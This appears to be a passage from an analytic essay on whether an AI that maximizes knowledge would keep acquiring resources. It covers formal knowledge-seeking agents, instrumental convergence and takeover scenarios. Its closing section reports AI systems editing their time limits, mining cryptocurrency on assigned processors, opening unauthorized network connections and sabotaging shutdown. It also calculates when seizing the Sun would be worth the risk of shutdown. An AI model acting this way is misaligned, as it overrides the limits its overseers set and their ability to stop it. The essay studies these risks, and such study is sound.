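A better argument for growth is that many savings can happen only once, such as those from colliding beams in physics and electronic detectors in astronomy. Suppose each equal advance in knowledge takes ten times as much computation as the last. A 200-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of standard chips would then allow only 2.3 more advances without using more energy.

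The reply is that science has often advanced by changing what it needed to scale up. AI weather models needed far less computing than physical ones, and faster chips were not the main reason. A proof can describe an object too large for any computer to store. Nobody knows the minimum computation for most discoveries, so there is no basis for saying that only 2.3 steps remain. This reply is weaker for measurements. Better algorithms can extract more from the photons a telescope collects, but they cannot recover information that never reached the mirror, so a question that depends on fainter light will eventually require more collecting area or more observing time.

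## What an AI that maximizes knowledge would be maximizing

An AI that maximizes knowledge would need a definition of knowledge precise enough to compare its possible actions. The definition determines whether it would eventually run out of things to learn. Computer scientists have worked out several such definitions for ideal agents, theoretical systems that always choose the best action by a given measure.

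### Seeking surprise

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. The agent needs no reward, unlike other models of ideal agents such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which maximize a reward that someone has to choose. It starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions and gives each one a weight, the probability that it is true. In the full theory, the hypotheses include every world that a computer program could simulate, and worlds with shorter programs get more weight.

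This agent looks for observations that are improbable under its hypotheses. The method works in a deterministic world, where an action in given circumstances can have only one result, because every surprise rules out some hypotheses. An observation compatible with only 10 of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses eliminates the other 990.

The method fails in a world with randomness. Suppose a television without a signal shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns every second, each giving log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of surprise. An experiment that decides between two equally likely theories gives 1 bit, and only once. The agent would therefore watch the television forever. Orseau acknowledged this defect in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

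### Information gain

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this problem with an agent that seeks changes in its beliefs instead of surprise. For a single action a, the expected information gain is

G(a) = Σₑ P(e|a) × Σₕ w(h|e) × log₂[w(h|e) / w(h)]

Here h is a hypothesis and e is a possible observation. The agent gives h the weight w(h) before the observation and w(h|e) after it. P(e|a) is the probability the agent currently assigns to observing e after action a. The inner sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The outer sum averages this over all possible observations.

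Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses about a button. Pressing it lights a lamp 90% of the time under the first hypothesis and 10% of the time under the second. If the lamp lights, the weight of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the gain is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If the lamp stays dark, the weight of the second hypothesis rises to 0.9 instead and the gain is the same, so the expected gain is also about 0.53 bits.

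The agent now has no reason to watch the television. Once it knows that the patterns are random and equally likely, every remaining hypothesis predicts them equally well, so the weights stay the same, each logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0, and the gain is zero.

Real research uses the same measure. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) describes Bayesian experimental design, which selects the experiments with the highest expected information gain, and active inference, a related approach that combines information gain with practical goals.

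Information gain measures how much beliefs change, not whether they become more accurate. If a misleading result convinces an agent of something false, the agent still records a gain, and it records another when later evidence corrects the mistake.

### Proofs and toy experiments

Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent does not treat noise as information and that it avoids inescapable traps, where it could learn nothing more. It also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. AIXI lacks this property because it can settle on a course of action that seems good enough and never find out what the alternatives would have done.

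According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), both kinds of knowledge-seeking agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic worlds, meaning that over time their choices become as good, by their own measure, as the best possible ones. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, and they do not establish how long learning will take.

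In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested simplified versions of these agents in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile dispensed a reward 75% of the time, though the knowledge-seeking agents were not maximizing reward. In one version of the experiment, the agents knew the layout of the maze but not where the dispenser was. In the other, they had to learn about each tile separately. The table gives the average share of reachable tiles that each agent visited, across 50 runs of 200 steps each.

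| What the agent maximizes | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Every tile a separate unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain | 77% | 99% |
| Surprise, measured by probability | 66% | 87% |
| Surprise, measured by the logarithm of probability | 66% | 73% |

When Aslanides put a source of random noise next to the starting point, both surprise-seeking agents stayed to watch it, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

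The difference between the columns matters more for a knowledge-maximizing AI. In the first column, the information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. Every action was then equally worthless to it, so it wandered at random. In the second column, the agent learned nothing about the other tiles by finding the dispenser, so it kept exploring.

### Why knowledge is hard to fake

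In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations. A reward-seeking agent would program the box to show the maximum reward, and an agent that seeks correct predictions would program it to show something predictable. Ring and Orseau argue that the early knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because it can learn more from the world outside. Orseau explained to Muehlhauser that an agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would be putting there.

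### A limit on total information

An agent's uncertainty has a standard measure, the entropy of its beliefs:

H = Σₕ w(h) × log₂[1/w(h)]

The expected information gain from an observation equals the expected fall in this entropy, because the logarithm in the formula for G equals log₂ w(h|e) − log₂ w(h). Averaged over all observations, the first term gives minus the expected entropy afterwards. The second term, with its minus sign, gives the entropy beforehand, because the new weights average out to the old ones.

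If the agent makes T observations and its expected entropy goes from H₀ to H₁, H₂ and so on, its total expected gain is

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_T₋₁ − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

The intermediate terms cancel. When the hypotheses are discrete, entropy cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed H₀, the entropy of the agent's starting beliefs.

Suppose an agent starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. The entropy of its beliefs is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. An ideal experiment rules out half of the hypotheses, leaving 512, and the next leaves 256. After ten such experiments, one hypothesis remains and the agent has gained all 10 bits. Weaker experiments would take longer to provide the same 10 bits, and further experiments could not add to that total.

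The limit applies to the average over all the worlds the agent considers possible. An agent can gain more if it lives in a world it thought very unlikely. Learning for certain that a one-in-a-million hypothesis is true gives the agent about 20 bits, even if it was almost certain of another hypothesis and so began with almost no entropy.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this limit in a proof about an agent that seeks both reward and information. The more information the agent expects from exploring, the more likely it is to explore. Because its starting entropy is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring eventually falls to zero.

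### When the limit is infinite

The limit is useful only if the starting entropy is finite, and with infinitely many hypotheses it may be infinite. A universal prior, the kind of starting belief in Orseau's theory, gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. A hypothesis whose shortest program is k bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (2008) proves that the entropy of any universal probability is infinite.

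The entropy can be infinite even though the weights add up to a finite total. As a simplified example, suppose all the hypotheses with programs of length k have a combined weight proportional to 1/k². The total weight is finite because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. But each hypothesis contributes about k bits times its weight to the entropy, so the whole group contributes about k × 1/k² = 1/k. Adding up the groups gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues keep the entropy finite by making the weights of complicated hypotheses fall slightly faster.

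A modest change in starting beliefs can therefore determine whether the agent has a finite or an infinite amount to learn. But infinite entropy does not guarantee endless learning, because there may be no available experiment that can distinguish the remaining hypotheses.

A time horizon or discounting also keeps the agent's calculations finite. Suppose each observation has eight possible results, so it can provide at most 3 bits on average. An agent that looks 1,000 observations ahead can expect at most 3,000 bits. If it instead values information 1% less for each step it has to wait, all future information together is worth at most 3/0.01 = 300 bits.

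These rules don't necessarily make the agent stop. If the horizon moves forward with the agent, there will always be another 1,000 observations ahead, and the agent will keep exploring while they can teach it something. A fixed final date does end its incentive to learn. If the agent discounts future information by 1% per step, a 10-bit discovery that takes 1,000 steps counts for only about 0.0004 bits today, so the agent would prefer trivial observations now to a large telescope later.

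### Free computing

These agents are assumed to have unlimited computation. The introduction to AIXIjs, Aslanides' demonstration software, describes the underlying theory as an account of what would be rational "if computation weren't an issue". An ideal agent immediately knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore give it 0 bits of information, since no possible observation depends on whether someone has written the proof down.

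Real computers cannot run the full theory. Leike and Hutter showed that with a finite horizon, a program can get arbitrarily close to the best policy if it runs long enough, but it generally cannot detect when it is close enough.

Even small versions can require a lot of computing. In Aslanides' simplest implementation, the computing the information-seeking agent needs grows in the worst case with the square of the number of hypotheses. In that case, going from 1,024 equally likely hypotheses to 2,048 takes four times the computing but raises the most the agent can learn from 10 bits to only 11. This resembles Rescher's logarithmic law, but it results from the program's design. Aslanides' other model avoids this growth by treating each tile separately.

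Energy does not appear in the formula either. If two experiments have the same expected information gain, the agent has no reason to prefer the one that uses less electricity. Energy matters to it only indirectly, for example if running out would prevent later observations. The goal of maximizing information gain therefore does not determine how many resources the agent would need, or whether it would keep acquiring them.

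### Laws of nature

An AI built to learn only the basic laws of nature might almost finish. The Standard Model of particle physics has about 25 constants that physicists have to measure. Writing each to ten decimal digits takes about 830 bits, far less than it takes to store this paragraph. The AI would then be like the agent in the maze with one hidden dispenser, which has no reason to explore further once it has found the dispenser.

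Such an AI could keep learning for longer by measuring physical constants more precisely. Each additional decimal digit of a constant adds only 3.3 bits, but when random errors limit precision, it requires 100 times as many measurements as the previous digit. If the constants have infinitely many digits, the AI could always learn more by making more measurements.

The AI could also never be certain that its laws were final. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then can refute it, and another hypothesis can always name a later date. A deeper law might appear only at energies no collider has reached. The AI would give such possibilities some weight, but it could come to expect very little information from testing them.

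### Particular facts

There are far more particular facts than laws. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Recording one molecule's position in three dimensions, to a thousandth of the container's width, takes about 30 bits, so recording them all takes about 7.5 × 10²³ bits. That is almost half a million times the data the LHC's experiments collected in 2024. Because the molecules keep moving, the record would be out of date in less than a microsecond.

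A finite region may contain a finite number of facts at any moment, but an AI inside it could not record them all in full detail, because its memory would be part of what it had to record. New events would also keep adding facts, so in practice the AI would never run out of facts to record.

Whether an information-seeking agent would care about these facts depends on its hypotheses. If they specify only the probabilities of random events, an agent that knows a coin is fair learns nothing from another toss. If each hypothesis instead specifies the complete history of the world, the same toss provides 1 bit of information, because it rules out half of the possible histories. The television's static would then count as knowledge too. The designer of a knowledge-maximizing AI would have to choose between these kinds of hypotheses, and the choice could determine whether the AI could ever nearly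 complete its goal.

### Theorems

There are infinitely many theorems, but most are worthless. An AI that maximized the number of theorems it proved could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and so on forever. To avoid this, it would need a measure of importance, which raises the same difficulty as Rescher's attempt to weigh scientific findings. Even an AI that pursued only interesting theorems might never finish, and some of those theorems would have proofs too long for it to write down.

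Information gain is hard to use as the missing measure. An ideal agent learns nothing from a proof, but an agent with limited computing could assign probabilities to statements it had not yet proved. If it was 90% sure of the Riemann hypothesis, it would gain only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, from a proof, compared with 1 bit from looking at a tossed coin. A mathematician would value the proof far more than the coin toss, partly for the methods and connections it contains.

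### Compression progress

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) offers a rival definition for agents with limited computing power. The agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Its reward is the number of bits each shorter encoding saves. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery.

Suppose an agent has recorded 10,000 positions of falling objects at 20 bits each, or 200,000 bits. It then finds a law of gravity that takes 1,000 bits to write down and predicts each position except for a small random error, which takes 5 bits to record. The record shrinks to 1,000 + 50,000 = 51,000 bits, and the agent earns a reward of 149,000. Later observations that fit the same law bring little reward, because the agent can already compress them. A more accurate law, such as Einstein's theory of gravity, could save more bits by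 explaining some of the remaining deviations.

Darkness and television static are both boring to this agent, because it can already compress a record of darkness almost completely and can't compress static at all. Isolated facts also bring little reward unless they reveal a pattern. The agent can gain from mathematics, because a theorem may replace a table of a million separately checked cases, and a short proof may replace a long one. Schmidhuber's agent also loses interest in data that would take more computation to compress than other data.

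This definition is closer to what scientists usually mean by understanding than information gain is. But it measures how much data a pattern explains, which is a poor guide to the pattern's importance. Suppose a machine encrypts a billion zeros with a secret 256-bit key. The result looks random, so the agent stores all one billion bits. When the machine reveals the key, the agent can replace the file with the key and a short program, for a reward of almost a billion bits. The machine could repeat this with a new key every day.

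An ideal information-seeking agent with unlimited computing power would learn at most 256 bits from each new key, and it could usually work out the key from the encrypted file before the machine revealed it. Orseau's argument that knowledge cannot be faked depends on that unlimited computing power. An agent with limited computing power could repeatedly earn large rewards for compression without learning anything new about nature.

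A fixed record of N bits can provide at most N bits of compression progress, so an agent must eventually collect new data to make more. It could continue forever only if the world, or a machine like this one, kept supplying patterns it had not yet found.

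## Would a knowledge-maximizing AI keep acquiring resources

Under some definitions of knowledge, such as information gain with finite starting uncertainty, an AI would eventually have almost nothing left to learn, but under most others it could always learn a little more. Whether it would keep acquiring resources to do so depends on what it would have to give up to get them and on what else it values.

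### Instrumental convergence

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro explained the idea in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because these would help with almost any goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that such a system would prefer to acquire resources early, since it could then use them for longer and keep others from taking them.

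The instrumental convergence thesis, as stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), holds that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Knowledge is one of these means for most agents, but it is the final goal of a knowledge-maximizing AI, whose means are energy for computing and matter for telescopes, colliders and laboratories.

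Bostrom argues that even an AI without rivals could have reason to acquire more than a modest amount of resources. If it could build a spacecraft that copies itself from materials it finds on the way, one successful launch could start the colonization of much of the observable universe. Because a launch would use so few resources, expansion might be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little use.

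*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions and assumes that the AI cares about the final state of some regions and is indifferent to others. In certain regions, the AI can take what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that replaces everything it uses and leaves a surplus. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. An AI that is indifferent to a region loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there, and it gains if the surplus lets it improve another region. The result assumes that the AI always finds the best possible plan.

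### Minsky's thought experiment

In the best-known illustration, an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute this speculation to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly" originated with him. However, in a passage reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the engineer Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, remembers him making a similar point around 1990 about a machine trying to play perfect chess.

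The goal in this story is harmless and finite, but the AI doesn't know in advance how much computing the proof will take. More computers raise its chance of success, and nothing in its goal counts against using the Earth to make them.

The actual proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 needed far less than a planet's resources. Even by a deliberately high estimate, it used only about as much electricity as CERN uses in a month. This refutes the idea that only an enormous computer could solve the problem. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is much weaker evidence about how a single-minded AI would behave, because nobody had given Claude the proof as its only final goal, or the means to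 take over the Earth.

The proof partly weakens the story, because the search took months and building a planet-sized computer would take far longer. An AI that expected to succeed with existing computers would delay the proof by stopping to build one. It would have a reason to build one if it expected a very long search, or if it could build and search at the same time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, sees the proof as a serious warning sign. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Williams thinks the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. This disagreement is about whether an AI could acquire vast resources, which is separate from whether it would try.

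### From humanity's power to the Sun's

Suppose knowledge follows a version of Rescher's logarithmic law, K = log₂ R, so that each doubling of resources adds one step. Let R be the power available over some fixed period. People now use about 20 trillion watts, counting all fuels as well as electricity, and the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The Sun's output is about 1.9 × 10¹³ times human use, or about 44 doublings, so capturing all of it would add about 44 steps. The table compares this with a square-root law, K = √R.

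| Power source | Watts | Steps added, logarithmic law | Knowledge relative to today, square-root law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's present use | 2 × 10¹³ | 0 | 1 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13 | 90 times |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44 | 4 million times |
| All the stars in the Milky Way | about 10³⁷ | 79 | 700 billion times |

Doubling humanity's current power use would take another 20 trillion watts. The 44th doubling would take half the Sun's output, about ten trillion times as much as the first. If power use grew by 3% a year, it would reach the Sun's output in a little over 1,000 years.

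An AI expanding beyond the solar system would gain steps more and more slowly. No spacecraft can travel faster than light, so the volume the AI can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Where matter is spread evenly, doubling the time multiplies the resources by eight and adds three steps. Bostrom notes that the accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually put the remaining galaxies out of reach.

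Each of these steps is still a gain. An AI that values only knowledge, and can get more resources without giving anything up, would keep acquiring them however small the gain became.

### Adding a cost

Now suppose that each unit of resources has a cost c, measured on the same scale as knowledge. The AI maximizes

a ln R − cR

where a is a constant that sets how much knowledge is worth. One more unit of resources brings a/R in knowledge and costs c. The AI gains as long as a/R is larger than c, so it stops at

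R = a/c

With a = 100 and c = 2, the AI stops at 50 units. If c falls to 0.2, it stops at 500. The total cost is the same in both cases, because cR = a. An AI with logarithmic returns therefore acquires resources in inverse proportion to their unit cost. If c were the price of computing, and AI chips kept delivering 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, the stopping point would rise about 54-fold in ten years. If c falls to zero, there is no stopping point.

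Expense or harm gives an AI a reason to stop acquiring resources only if the AI cares about it. An AI that values only knowledge would care about an electricity bill or a polluted river only if it led to less knowledge later. The past costs of colliders, telescopes and computing can therefore help predict how much such an AI would gain from more resources, but its goal and the constraints on it determine whether it stops acquiring them.

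The shape of the curve can still affect what the AI does when acquiring resources is risky. Let R now be the total energy used, measured in years of humanity's present consumption. If people allowed the AI to use power at humanity's present rate for 5 billion years, it would gain log₂(5 × 10⁹), or about 32 steps. If it seized the Sun's whole output for the same period, it would gain 32 + 44 = 76. Suppose that people would shut it down after a failed attempt, leaving it with no gain. With logarithmic returns, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 32/76, or about 42%. If knowledge were proportional to resources, a chance of one in 19 trillion would be enough. Diminishing returns would therefore make the AI much more cautious, but they would do little to deter one that is almost sure to succeed.

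### Curiosity as a safeguard

Some people have proposed making AI safe by giving it a desire for knowledge. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said that a "maximally curious" AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity, because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. He compared this to the Earth being more interesting than Mars. He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

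Scott Alexander rejected Musk's plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He pointed out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely ends well for the flies. He argued that a curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. Defenders of the plan can reply that studying captives wouldn't show how a free society develops, so the AI would have a reason to leave some people alone, but this would protect only as many people as the AI needed to observe.

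Alexander also expects the AI to lose interest in people once it has learned enough about them. The best reply is that human societies keep producing new languages, inventions and conflicts. These would matter to an AI that valued particular facts, but perhaps not to one that wanted only general laws.

Alexander thinks simulations could make living people unnecessary, since the AI might scan everyone, destroy the originals and run simplified copies that need little computing power. However, a simulation contains only what the AI put into it, and the AI would need real people to find out where it was wrong. An ideal information-seeking agent would learn nothing from a simulation built entirely from what it already knows, though an AI with limited computing power could learn a lot from one.

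Finally, Alexander imagines the AI taking the Earth apart to build a huge particle accelerator. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an artificial superintelligence that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

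### The value of irreplaceable things

The strength of the efficiency argument depends on how much knowledge the AI would lose by sparing the Earth. The Earth makes up about 0.22% of the mass of the Sun's planets. With logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources adds one step of knowledge, an AI that used all the other planets and left the Earth alone would give up only about 0.003 steps. The Earth also receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose even less by leaving that light alone.

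The Earth is also the only place known to have life, which took about 4 billion years to reach its present state. If the AI destroyed the Earth, it could not go back to study it when new questions arose. Suppose there is a 1% chance that living people and ecosystems would eventually provide one step that nothing else could. Preserving them would then be worth 0.01 steps on average, about three times what the AI would gain from the Earth's matter. Under these assumptions, even an AI that cared only about knowledge would preserve the Earth.

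This reply applies only after the AI has reached other planets, when sparing the Earth would be a small sacrifice. An AI built on the Earth would start with only the Earth's resources, and leaving half of them to people would set it back a full step. It might also be able to keep most of the information in frozen samples, detailed records and a small population. Curiosity is therefore a better reason to preserve some people than to let everyone live well, and it gives the AI no reason to keep people who might switch it off.

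Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that anyone could reliably make an AI curious in the intended sense. Alexander imagines developers who reward an AI for exploring jungles and distant moons. The AI might learn to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. Or it might learn to value complexity and replace people with random noise. An ideal agent that followed the information-gain formula would avoid both mistakes, but developers cannot simply write such a goal into today's models.

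Yudkowsky and Soares cite xAI's own model, Grok, as evidence. In 2025, after xAI told it not to avoid well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This shows how hard it is to control a model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence of what a truly curious AI would do. Alexander accepts that unreliable training is a problem for every other goal too, but he still prefers an AI that follows orders, because people could tell it to stop if an experiment in curiosity went wrong.

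### Objections to instrumental convergence

Several philosophers question the general argument that AIs would behave dangerously because resources are useful to them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the time and the risk of failure outweigh the likely benefit. Similarly, it would be irrational for an AI that wanted only to deliver milk as soon as possible to start by accumulating computers.

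Gallow then asks what an AI would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible ones. In a single decision, the AI is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. But Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, in many cases a bias towards keeping its present desires, and a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose an AI can take one prize now or wait to choose among nine others. If its preferences are random, the first prize is its favourite only 10% of the time, so it will usually wait.

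Critics can answer that resources are valuable largely because they allow more choices later, so Gallow concedes much of the thesis by accepting the last of these biases. Gallow replies that more choices do not always mean more power or safety. For example, playing Russian roulette repeatedly gives a survivor more decisions than taking a safe option that ends the game.

The result about random desires matters less for a knowledge-maximizing AI, because its goal isn't random and more resources usually help with it. The distinction between having resources and pursuing them still applies, because acquiring resources takes time and energy that the AI could spend on research. It would have to compare the knowledge it expected from new resources with the knowledge it could gain from that research.

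*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), by Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad, argues that the leading theorems don't establish that AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity. An AI could have some reason to gain power without having enough reason to disempower everyone else. The logarithmic calculation partly fills this gap for an AI that only maximizes knowledge and has free resources, since even a tiny gain is enough reason to acquire more. It doesn't fill the gap for an AI with several goals, which might stop as soon as pursuing more knowledge interfered with another goal.

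Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes the more basic objection that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the set of possibilities its designers gave it to search. A chess program considers only legal moves, so faster hardware would never lead it to consider stealing another computer. This argument is convincing for chess programs but less so for modern AI agents, which can run commands, use websites and sometimes spend money, because acquiring resources is already among the actions they can choose.

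### What could limit the appetite

Giving an AI a finite goal may not stop it from acquiring more and more resources. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be certain that it counted correctly, so if using more resources has no downside, it could keep acquiring them to check again.

Even a tiny penalty for using resources would stop this. Suppose an AI is 99.9% sure that its proof of a theorem is correct. Each check has a 90% chance of exposing any remaining error, which the AI can then correct, and carries a penalty of a trillionth of a correct proof's value. The AI stops after nine checks, because a tenth would add slightly less than a trillionth to its confidence. Designers could also put a budget into the goal itself, such as answering a list of questions with at most a million kilowatt-hours. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*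 gives the goal of using as few resources as possible as an exception to the usual drive to acquire them.

Discounting the future makes an AI reject projects whose benefits arrive slowly, but Bostrom shows that it does not make the AI stop expanding after a certain date. Today, the AI would give almost no weight to either the benefits or the downsides of an expedition launched in a million years. When that time comes, it will weigh them as it would for an expedition launched now.

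Laws and markets can make it harder for an AI to acquire resources. An AI that has to buy electricity and land will face higher prices as it buys more, and it may lose its equipment if it breaks the law. These limits work only while people or other AIs can enforce them, unless the AI also values obeying them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, an AI trades with others only as long as it gains more from trade than it would from force. As Bostrom points out, rivals might leave a late-starting AI with nothing to claim. The same competition also gives an AI that starts early a reason to acquire resources quickly.

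### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, has proposed avoiding the problem by building an AI with no goals of its own. He and his colleagues described this "Scientist AI" in February 2025, and in June he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system would produce theories that might explain the available data, with a probability for each. Another would use these theories to answer questions. If someone asked whether a drug would work, for example, it would give a probability and would not act to make its answer come true.

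More computing power would make the answers more accurate, but the system would not take steps to get it. People would decide whether to buy more computers or run an experiment. Bengio also wants to use the system as a guard for AI agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high.

It may be hard to keep knowledge separate from action. If the system can identify the most informative experiment at each step, a simple program could run those experiments one after another, and together they would behave like an agent. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build agents. Even if the separation held, science could keep using more resources, because people chose to build all the colliders and data centres described so far.

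### Evidence from current models

No pure knowledge maximizer exists. The information-seeking agents that come closest have explored only small simulated worlds, and companies train language models for many tasks. Evidence about resource-seeking therefore comes from AI systems with ordinary assignments.

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported an early example from automated research. When experiments run by its AI Scientist system exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

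A more striking case involved ROME, an agent that researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described around the start of 2026. During training, it used some of its assigned processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection from the company's network to an outside computer. Its tasks required neither. The researchers treated this as a side effect of reinforcement learning. The incident shows that an agent can take resources for unauthorized uses without instructions, but not that ROME had a lasting goal of accumulating them.

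The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests, published in 2025, measured what models can do, not what they are inclined to do. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that copied themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

Related experiments on self-preservation show how much the wording of a task can affect a model's behavior. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials, but in only 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. Two Google DeepMind researchers then found that o3 always complied if the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over the problems. In later tests, Palisade found that some other models,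 including Grok 4, sometimes interfered even when explicitly instructed not to.
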